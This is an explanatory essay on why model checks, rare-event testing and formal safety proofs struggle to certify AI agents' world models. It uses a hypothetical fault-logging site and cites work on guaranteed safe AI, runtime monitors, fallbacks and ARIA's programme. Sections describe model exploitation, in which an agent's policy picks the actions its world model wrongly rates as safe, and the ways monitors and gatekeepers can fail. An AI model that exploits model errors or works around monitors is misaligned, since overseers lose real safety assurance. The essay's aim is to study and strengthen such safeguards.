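Using critics that fail for different reasons is safer. CriticAL's p-values and the checks of Xu and colleagues depend on simulated data, so a language model's judgement that a program is right cannot change them. However, a language model's blind spots can still affect the choice of statistics. People who know the site can add other statistics, and a safety team can require certain checks regardless of the agent's assessment, such as a check for dependence between days.

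### Familiar datasets

A language model's success on public datasets may partly reflect memory. The eight schools, the dugongs and the radon measurements appear in textbooks, code repositories and online tutorials, often with a recommended model. A language model trained on these sources can write a good program without working it out from the data, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would model an unfamiliar factory.

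BoxLM's simulated datasets address part of this concern, because the language model cannot have seen those numbers before, but it could still recognise the type of problem. Dürr removed all the names from the football results to disguise them, but the agent noticed 18 units that met in pairs and produced counts from 0 to 7. It concluded that the data came from a sport and immediately wrote a standard football model. In a Stan forum thread also called *AutoStan*, its creator says it is hard to find a dataset that is really new to such an agent.

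Recognising a familiar problem is useful when the familiar model is right, but the agent may wrongly treat a new environment as a familiar one, as BoxLM did with the falcons. A fair test for a safety application would therefore use environments that resemble textbook cases but differ in a way that matters. For example, a fault log might look like ordinary negative binomial data except that faults cluster after maintenance.

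### Testing the agent itself

Automation makes it practical to run many more checks. An agent can fit dozens of candidate models, look for odd values in every column and repeat the analysis when new data arrive. Automation will also produce more errors for people to review. In the *AutoStan* thread, a user named Aki says agents are useful for exploring models faster, but warns about overfitting and says users still need to understand the output because agents "do make silly things, too".

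A complete record makes that review easier. In *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow*, Sun, Gordon and Ge (2026) present a system in which specialised agents explore models, run the inference, interpret the diagnostics and document every modelling decision. They describe its predictions on PosteriorDB datasets as competitive. From such a record, a reviewer can see how many models the agents tried and which checks led to each change. She needs to know this to judge how much of the final model's score may be due to selection.

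The record doesn't show what the agent would have done with different data, but an analyst can find out by running the agent again, which is hardly practical with a human statistician. If the agent's version, prompt and settings are fixed, she could simulate 1,000 logs from an unsafe site, have the agent build and check a model for each, and count how often it declares the site safe. If it never did, she could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate for sites of that kind was below about 0.3 per cent. Dürr's six runs produced about 220,000 tokens of output in total, so 1,000 similar runs would produce about 37 million, and the sampling would require additional computation. She would have to repeat the test for each new version of the agent.

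## What can no check on past data detect?

Checks on a fitted model compare its predictions with existing data, which may contain no sign of some dangers. At a second, hypothetical industrial site, daily faults follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2, except that each day has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling into a different regime with mean 30, perhaps because the cooling for the whole building fails. The probability that a year includes no such day is (1 − 1/2,000)^365, or about 0.83.

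In such a year the daily fault counts in the log follow a Poisson distribution exactly. Their variance-to-mean ratio centres on 1, the LOO-PIT values are uniform, and the model fails a check at the 5 per cent level no more often than it would at a site that really is Poisson. But the true probability of 10 or more faults in a day is about 5.5 in 10,000, more than five times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

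| | Year with no bad day | Year with one bad day of 30 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years | 83% | 15% |
| Typical variance divided by mean | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lead of the true distribution over the Poisson in log score | −0.18 nats | +45 nats |

In a year with no bad days, the wrong Poisson model gets a better log score than the true distribution, because the true distribution assigns a little probability each day to a disaster that doesn't happen. Over many years the true distribution scores about 8 nats a year better on average, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the bad days. A single bad day would also refute the Poisson model, which gives a count of 30 a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. Runtime monitoring could detect this, but too late to help on that day.

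An analyst who thinks of the bad regime is only slightly better off. Suppose she starts with equal odds on the plain Poisson model and the model with the regime. A clean year lowers her probability for the regime from 50 to 45 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent would take 16 clean years. Until then, her answer about safety depends mostly on her starting odds.

### How many clean days would be enough?

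If bad days occur independently with probability p, the probability of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out values of p above 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the log must be long enough that such values would produce a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is 82 years. For small probabilities, the number of days is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

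| Limit on the daily probability | Clean days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 8,200 |

Even a safe site would probably fail this test. If a site's daily fault counts really are Poisson with mean 2, the chance that every one of 30,000 days has fewer than 10 faults is about one in four. If one day has 10 or more, the number of days required rises to about 47,000.

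On its own, a year without a 10-fault day rules out only probabilities above about 1 in 122 for such a day. The Poisson analysis of the original log gave a much lower figure, 1 in 21,000, because it assumed that days with 10 faults arise in the same way as days with 2. A year of data can't test that assumption.

Pooling sites shortens the wait if the sites are alike and their bad days are independent. Eighty-two sites could then supply the evidence in a year. But if heatwaves cause the bad days and all the sites are in one region, the analyst learns little more from a mild year at all of them than from a mild year at one. Similarly, if bad days come in runs of ten, she needs about ten times as many days.

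Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

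Extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from six programs and calculated how long testers would wait for the last bug they had to remove. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another way to avoid the wait is to calculate the small probability from larger ones that engineers can measure. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, two of them will fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. As with the cooling pumps, the result depends on independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. Those programs were unreliable enough to fail during the experiment. Butler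 and Finelli conclude that, for very reliable programs, experiments can disprove a model of joint failure but never prove it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in Bayesian terms. Starting from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance about the failure rate, they found that after a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

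t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a clean year, the chance of another is therefore only even, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. They also describe data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Fast computers have since made very long software tests affordable. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the question then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Simulation helps less for the fault site than for software. Engineers can run the real program on an emulator, but simulating 30,000 days at the site means running the world model, which will reproduce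 its own assumption about bad days.

### What the theorems rule out

The figure of 30,000 days holds for any distribution of fault counts, provided the days are independent and conditions stay the same. If the specification instead limited an average, such as the mean cost of faults per day, there might be no number of days that is enough.

This follows from a theorem in Bahadur and Savage's *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956) about independent observations from an unknown distribution. The distribution belongs to a set in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose a test has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying that a site's mean is below a limit, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. Then it also has at most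 a 5 per cent chance of certifying a site whose mean really is below the limit, so it does no better than ignoring the data and certifying one site in 20 at random.

Suppose faults at a site cost £2,000 a day on average, and there is also a one-in-a-million daily chance of a disaster costing £10 billion, which raises the average by about £10,000. A year's records will miss the disaster with probability 0.9996, so each possible result of a test on those records is almost equally likely with or without the disaster risk. Making the disaster rarer and proportionally more expensive brings that probability as close to 1 as we like, while the average stays at about £12,000, above the limit. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) uses the same construction for e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet against a hypothesis, and shows that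 the problem remains even if the winnings can be unlimited.

Knowing that costs can't be negative helps show that their mean is above a given value, but a safety claim needs an upper limit on the mean. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, develop valid tests for showing that the mean of non-negative data is above a given value. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out to show that no useful upper bound on the mean exists for non-negative data without further restrictions. The problem also affects methods that promise guarantees without a model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that when outcomes are unbounded in both directions, no method valid for every distribution can guarantee a finite confidence interval for the mean.

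*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a different theorem, which covers any proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper, as the log score is, if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. The theorem applies when all the expected scores are finite and the set of possible distributions includes every mixture of its members. If the set contains a distribution with a heavier tail than the true one, it also contains a forecast with the wrong kind of tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible.

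Their proof mixes a small share λ of the heavy-tailed distribution F into the true distribution G. The expected score changes by a vanishing amount as λ shrinks, but the mixture keeps the heavy tail however small λ is. For a safety claim, the opposite mistake matters more, where the forecast is G and the world follows the mixture. The same argument covers it. Under the log score, the forecast loses at most

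λ × D(F, G)

a day on average, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of G from F. For the second fault site, λ is 1/2,000 and D is 53, so the bound is 0.027 nats a day. The actual loss is 0.022. If the bad regime were a hundred times rarer, the bound would be a hundred times smaller, though the far tail would still belong to the bad regime.

This theorem is about expected scores, so even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee a clear difference in score between two forecasts with different tails. It applies to features of the extreme tail, such as the largest possible value or the rate at which the tail decays. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practitioners often want something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which suitable scores can assess. Such scores can also assess the probability of 10 or more faults, but having only 82 years of data makes that difficult.

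### When actions change the data

The second site's bad regime eventually appears in the log, but other regimes stay absent until someone takes the action that would produce them. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, without further assumptions, the distribution of passive observations never determines the results of all possible interventions. For one family of models, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite passive data.

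Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, demonstrated the problem with images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The neural networks they trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time. The networks' answers differed from shape-based labels for 26 per cent of the edits, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The held-out images couldn't reveal this disagreement because shape and colour led to the same answers there.

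More images of the same kind would not have helped either. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from passive data. Suppose two models fit everything observed but disagree about 40 per cent of the allowed interventions. For at least one of the two, the method's expected error is 20 per cent or more if that model is true. More data does not lower this limit if the conditions that separate the two models never occur in it.

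An agent that acts on a site can bring about conditions that are rare or absent in past data. Suppose the operators have always stopped the production line when three alarms sound together. The log then contains few days with many faults, and a model fitted to it may predict that three alarms are harmless. An agent that relies on this model could keep the line running, and faults that used to end at three could spread to 30.

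Test results from before a software repair may not hold after it. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Testers therefore need a new run without failures after each repair before they can trust the program. Similarly, an agent that adjusted the fault site every month would never collect 30,000 days of data under one set of conditions.

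### When a policy seeks out the model's errors

Using a world model to choose actions creates a further problem, because the choice can favour actions whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 maintenance schedules, each with a true probability of 0.0002 of 10 or more faults in a day, which is twice the limit. The model's estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale, but they have independent errors with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A schedule chosen at random will appear to meet the limit about 16 per cent of the time. The schedule with the lowest estimate will almost certainly appear to meet it, typically with an estimated probability of about 0.00002.

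This is the same selection effect that makes the best of 1,000 equally good models look better than it is. Here it affects the choice of action. The agent has picked the schedule for which the model is most overoptimistic, so testing the model on randomly chosen schedules would reveal no bias. *RENEW* (2026) describes the general mechanism, called model exploitation, in which a policy trained inside a learned model can find transitions that the model predicts wrongly and earn high returns there that don't carry over to the real environment.

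*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this is hard to rule out. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, every pair of models is exploitable unless at least one model rates all policies equally good or both rank all policies identically. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a standard measure of long-run reward. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies, and restricting the agent to a short list of policies does not, in general, guarantee that two models are unexploitable.

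The theorem shows that the two rankings must conflict somewhere, but perhaps only between policies of almost equal value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines a relaxed version that tolerates small conflicts, and derives a planning horizon within which an agent avoids larger ones. A short horizon helps because errors accumulate. If a model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1 per cent at each step, its probability for any outcome can be off by up to 10 percentage points after ten steps and 63 after a hundred.

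Model exploitation isn't always visible in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, probably because the agent planned only a few steps ahead and replanned after every step. Replanning corrects errors that the agent survives and notices, but it offers much less protection when the first error causes the disaster. A small gap in average returns is also weak evidence about an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

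### Going beyond the log

Engineers still have to make decisions about rare events, and they can extrapolate beyond their data in several ways. Each replaces missing observations with an assumption.

Extreme value theory extrapolates from moderately large values to larger ones. As Brehmer and Strokorb explain, it assumes that the largest value in a growing sample, after suitable shifting and rescaling, settles into a distribution of the form

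G(x) = exp[−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)]

The extreme value index γ (gamma) is positive for heavy tails that decay like a power of x and negative for tails that end at a finite point. Poisson and negative binomial counts don't strictly satisfy the assumption, because their tails fall in steps that stay large relative to the remaining probability, but an analyst can still extend the tail in a similar way.

Extrapolation works well at the negative binomial site. If she fits a geometric tail to the average pattern of the roughly 40 days a year with 5 or more faults, the extrapolated probability of 10 or more faults is 0.0062, close to the true 0.0059. At the second site, a clean year contains only ordinary days, so the same method gives a probability of less than 1 in a billion for 20 or more faults, while the true value is about 1 in 2,000. Extrapolation assumes that the extremes come from the same process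 as the days used to fit the tail.

Physical limits can supply the bound that is missing in Bahadur and Savage's theorem. If the site could never log more than 40 faults in a day, then, with 95 per cent confidence, a regime absent from a year's log could add only about 0.3 faults to the daily average. If the site had only nine machines and each shut down until morning after one fault, 10 faults in a day would be impossible, and no data would be needed to show that the specification holds. This reasoning fails if the limit isn't real, for example if a crew restarts a machine after its first fault. Zhu and Duchi note that medical costs or insurance losses may have no credible upper limit.

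Stress tests deliberately create harsh conditions. If hot weather causes the bad regime, engineers could heat the building and see it within a day. They would still need to know how often such heat occurs, but they could estimate that from local temperature records, which may go back much further than the fault log. Littlewood and Strigini point out that surviving a severe test implies safety under milder conditions only if the source of stress is identifiable and the system responds to it smoothly. Neither is usually true of software, because a particular combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail.

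Some systems can be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test input takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. Flight control computers, however, receive ten or more inputs a second.

Another option is to design experiments. Like Murphy's agent, the method of Khanzadeh and colleagues chooses interventions on which the candidate models disagree. It discards every candidate that predicts a result wrongly, and stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention within a cost limit. If the true model was among the original candidates and the observations are exact, those predictions are all correct. For the digit images, the method took 13.6 interventions per image on average.

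The guarantee fails if the candidates all share a false assumption. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, certificates covering interventions on that unit could be void without warning. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 per cent of these void certificates, so random tests are useful but incomplete checks even after a designed experiment has finished.

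Conservative Bayesian inference makes the remaining assumption explicit. Instead of a full prior, the analyst states one belief, for instance that she is 90 per cent confident that the daily probability of 10 or more faults is at most 1 in 100,000. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. If θ is her initial confidence, ε the probability she believes in, and L the safety limit, then after n clean days her confidence that the site meets the limit is at least

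θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

For the fault site, a clean year raises her confidence only from 90 to 90.3 per cent. She needs about 23 clean years to reach 95 per cent, which is much less than 82 but still far longer than the log covers.

Nearly all of her confidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as experience with similar sites. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If we start from ignorance, the expected probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes. But it would take about 820 years to confirm, from clean days alone, that a single earlier site had a daily probability below 1 in 100,000.

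## What does a safety proof gain from a model that has passed its checks?

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate those effects by allowing for at least everything the real environment can do.

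They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three levels strong enough. The Poisson sum that wrongly certifies the negative binomial site would reach Level 10, since it is an exact calculation short enough for a person to check. The mistake is in the world model, for which they have a separate scale:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
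| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned distribution over causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have proposed |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

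Language models that write probabilistic programs could produce world models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the results. The credence test at Level 2 only compares the machine's models with human ones. A learned distribution over models of the fault site would pass if it gave reasonable weight to the engineers' Poisson and negative binomial models, even if nobody had thought of a cooling failure. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. That is too high for a statistical model like the Poisson, because nobody has derived it from the physics of the machines. The checks of the Bayesian workflow fit most naturally into the audit at Level 3.

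### From the model to the site

To turn a proof about a model into a claim about the site, we need a bound on the difference between them. One measure is the total variation distance δ, taken over all events A:

δ = max |P_site(A) − P_model(A)|

Failure is one of these events, so

P_site(failure) ≤ P_model(failure) + δ

For the fault log, the proved probability is 0.000046 and the limit is 0.0001, so the proof carries over to the real site if δ is at most about 0.00005. The table shows how four possible sites differ from a Poisson model with rate 2, and how often a year-long log from each would pass the check on the ratio of variance to mean.

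| Site | δ | Proved probability plus δ | True probability of 10 or more faults | Logs that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 2 | 0 | 0.000046 | 0.000046 | 95% |
| Poisson, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a bad day | 0.0005 | 0.00055 | 0.00055 | 79% |
| Negative binomial, variance 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.00015 | 60% |
| Negative binomial, variance 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0059 | Almost none |

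Three of these sites break the specification, and two of them usually pass the check. A site can therefore pass even when δ is more than 400 times too large.

Collecting more data is not a practical way to make δ small enough. Fault-free days are common, so their probability is fairly easy to estimate, but after a year the 95 per cent margin of error is still 0.035. Narrowing it to 0.00005 would take about 180 million days. The analyst could instead bound the difference for the failure event alone, but doing that from data would require measuring the failure probability directly, which would take decades and make the proof unnecessary.

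### A small chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.90 over 1,000 steps but only 0.37 over 10,000. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second completes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. Keeping the total risk from model error below 1 in 10,000 over a year of daily steps would require ε below about 1 in 3.65 million.

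In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) proved a closely related result for two models whose states can be paired so that the probabilities of the next step from paired states differ by at most ε. The probability of any event within n steps then differs between the models by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives an example that reaches this bound exactly, so no tighter general bound exists. The result depends on how we define closeness. Bian and Abate show that under another definition in the literature, the difference could reach 1 in two steps, however small ε is.

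ε has to hold in every state the system can reach, whatever has happened before, including states that only a new policy would visit. Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain how to obtain ε, and a good track record gives only a very weak bound. Suppose the model was never wrong in 365 daily steps. With 95 per cent confidence, ε is then below 0.0082, which guarantees only a 5 per cent chance of no errors over the next year. Even this assumes that the analyst can recognise an error, which is difficult when, for example, a day with 7 faults is possible under both the Poisson and the negative binomial model.

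An expert could instead state her doubt about the model as a whole. This doubt does not grow with the number of steps, but it limits what a proof can achieve. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its main argument is correct. They were writing about the safety of particle physics experiments, but the same reasoning applies to a world model:

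P(failure) = P(failure | model right) P(model right) + P(failure | model wrong) P(model wrong)

Suppose the analyst is 99 per cent sure that the site is Poisson, and that otherwise it is the negative binomial site with variance 4. The total probability is 0.99 × 0.000046 + 0.01 × 0.0059, or about 0.000105, so the site fails. More than half of this comes from her 1 per cent of doubt. If she changed the maintenance schedule and proved a probability of one in a billion under the Poisson model, the total would still be 0.000059, assuming the change made no difference at a negative binomial site. A passed variance check would help more because it would almost rule out the negative binomial model, though it would hardly reduce her doubt about rare bad days.

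### Allowing for more than the model predicts

Critics of guaranteed safe AI see the gap between model and world as its main weakness. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer that researchers analyse specific threats directly. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, describes formal verification as a complete guarantee given specified assumptions. It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

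Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original framework, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer Hatfield-Dodds and another critic, Andrew Dickson. Dickson cites the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers verified the lander's software but proved nothing about the physical landing. Ammann accepts that guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper bound of 50 for a temperature can still be correct. In the framework's formal definition, a world model can return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe under all of them. If each set contains the true distribution, the guarantee holds in reality without any δ.

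For the fault site, the analyst could allow the rate to take any value in a range and to change every day. The specification then holds if the top of the range is at most about 2.19. That covers a small drift in the rate, but not a cooling failure. If she extends the range to 30 to cover a cooling failure, the worst-case probability is almost 1 and the verifier rejects the site. It would also reject a site that really was Poisson with rate 2. She could add a limit on how often bad days occur, but the limit would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and a year's log is too short to justify that.

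Sound over-approximations can also be informative where the structure of a problem limits what can go wrong, although a comment on Ammann's post dismisses this claim and the fault site shows why it is difficult to achieve. Ammann's example is a test of whether a virus can infect people. Instead of simulating a whole body, scientists could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if none of the pairs lets it enter. Because the test over-approximates the risk, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It is sound only if viruses have no other way into a cell and the predictions about the proteins are reliable. Experiments could refute those assumptions but could not prove them, even after a series of successes.

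Ammann limits the approach to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots.

### Letting the data choose the set

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the posterior to decide which theories of the world to guard against. Their method works like this:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
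2. Keep each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Judge a proposed action by the remaining theory that predicts the most harm, and block the action if that prediction is above the limit.

Suppose the true theory has prior probability p. If α is below 0.05p, then with probability at least 95 per cent the true theory stays in the set at all times, so the method never underestimates the harm. This holds even if the observations are not independent.

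Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten options with unknown rewards and died if a reward exceeded a threshold. The safeguard blocked almost everything when α was near 0, but when α was near 1 it blocked little and the agent often died.

The fault site shows both the benefit and the drawback of this caution. Suppose the analyst gives a prior probability of 1 per cent to the theory with rare bad days and 99 per cent to the plain Poisson theory, and sets α just below 0.0005. After a clean year, the theory with bad days still has a posterior probability of 0.8 per cent, so it stays in the set and the method rightly rejects the site. But if the site really were Poisson, the method would still reject it until it had been clean for about 16 years. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem.

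They also state that the bounds need the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If the analyst considers only Poisson theories but the site is the negative binomial one with variance 4, ten years of logs will typically leave only theories with rates close to 2 in the set. These all meet the specification, so the method approves the unsafe site.

### Monitors and fallbacks

The other part of Ammann's reply is that engineers can watch the system as it runs and switch to a safer one when the model fails. Robotics researchers have worked this out in detail. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes ModelPlex, a method that derives a monitor from a verified model and proves that the monitor is correct. The monitor sits between the controller and the motors. It blocks any command that the model does not allow and hands control to a safe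 fallback. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds a check on the robot's surroundings. At regular intervals, the monitor tests whether the model could have produced the latest change in the sensor readings.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* when the fallback can restore safety. A vetoed command has had no physical effect, so the fallback can take over from a safe state. But if the robot has already moved in a way the model rules out, the monitor can only detect this afterwards, which may be too late.

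Engineers can also shorten the period that each proof has to cover. In the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann discusses, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier only has to show, over about two steps at a time, that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. The benefit comes from measuring the real state before each new proof, so that an error the system survives does not carry over into the next one. Shortening the proofs does not by itself stop errors from accumulating. With ε = 0.0001, each two-step proof holds with probability 0.9998, but the probability that 5,000 in a row all hold is 0.37, the same as for one proof over 10,000 steps.

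A fallback that engineers can test directly makes a safety claim much easier to support. Suppose an automatic cut-off stops the production line after nine faults, so that a day reaches 10 only if the cut-off fails. Before the cut-off was installed, the site had a year without any 10-fault day. From that record, we can be 97.5 per cent confident that fewer than 1 day in 99 would reach 10 faults without the cut-off. The line would then meet the specification even if the cut-off failed about once in 100 uses, and 370 tests without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that the cut-off is at least this reliable.

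Together, the clean year and the tests support the specification with 95 per cent confidence, without any assumption about the distribution of fault counts. Reaching that confidence from clean days alone would take 82 years. The evidence from the clean year still depends on days being independent and conditions staying the same, and the tests have to resemble real bad days. As with the cooling pumps, a shared cause such as a power fault would make the tests misleading. Stopping is also not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state, because switching off its controller in traffic would be dangerous.

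| Part of Ammann's reply | What has to be true | What data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The model's set contains everything the environment does | An event outside the set refutes it, but past data cannot confirm it |
| Short horizons | The system survives most errors until the next measurement | Engineers can introduce errors on purpose, but only kinds they have thought of |
| Monitoring | Warning signs appear early enough to act on | Records of earlier failures show how quickly they developed, if there were any |
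| Fallback | The backup works when the model fails | Direct tests measure its reliability, if they resemble real failures |

A safety proof's guarantee is conditional on the model, and monitoring is a way to check whether that condition still holds. The commenter on Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This overlooks the guarantee's dependence on the model.

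### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, which funds the largest programme based on these ideas, has revised its plans since 2024. It originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that ARIA changed its plans because AI progressed faster than it had expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

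David Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, wrote in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general AI models to acquire many of the skills ARIA had planned to pay a specialised team to develop. ARIA therefore first moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme also dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, and Ammann has taken over as director.

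This choice avoids some of the difficulties with world models. Programmers wrote the software and can state exactly what each instruction should do, but nobody wrote the rules for how machines at the fault site break down. Verified software still depends on assumptions about its hardware and about what an attacker can do.

The revised thesis gives auditing a central role. Ammann expects that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. ARIA therefore wants tools that help people examine these by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also wants monitors that compare new observations with the model, as an extra layer of defence. For scientific models of systems whose causes are uncertain, such as those in epidemiology, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency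 rather than correctness.

### What checks contribute to a proof

The checks of the Bayesian workflow can help with this auditing by exposing a clearly wrong model before engineers spend months on proofs about it. An example is the Poisson model of the site whose counts are negative binomial with variance 4.

Checks can also show where the data support the model. Suppose the log contains no days above 25 degrees. The analyst can leave out one range of temperatures at a time and test whether the model predicts it from the others, but she has no evidence about hotter days. The engineers can then restrict the proof to days up to 25 degrees and let a fallback run the site on the rest:

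P(failure) ≤ P(failure on a day up to 25 degrees) + P(hotter day) × P(fallback fails on a hotter day)

If 5 days a year are hotter and the fallback fails on 1 in 1,000 of them, the second part is about 0.000014. Adding the Poisson model's 0.000046 gives 0.00006, which is within the limit. Weather records can support the figure of 5 days, and about 3,000 successful tests in realistic heat could support the fallback's failure rate. The figure for cooler days still relies on the Poisson model's estimate of rare events.

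The fitted model can also help the analyst set alarms. Under the Poisson model, a day with 8 or more faults should occur about once every 2.5 years, so an alarm set at 8 would rarely go off by mistake. At the negative binomial site with variance 4, the alarm would go off every 51 days on average, which would soon discredit the Poisson model. At the site with variance 2.2, it would go off every 1.3 years on average, so the analyst would need many years to notice the difference from the Poisson rate.

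An alarm based on daily totals would come too late on the day of a cooling failure, but one that counts faults as they happen could help. If 30 faults are spread evenly over 24 hours, an alarm at the eighth fault would go off after 6.4 hours, leaving about an hour and a half to stop the line before the tenth fault at 8 hours. An alarm at the sixth fault would leave more than three hours, but at a Poisson site it would go off by mistake about every two months. If all 30 faults come within a minute, neither alarm would leave time to act.
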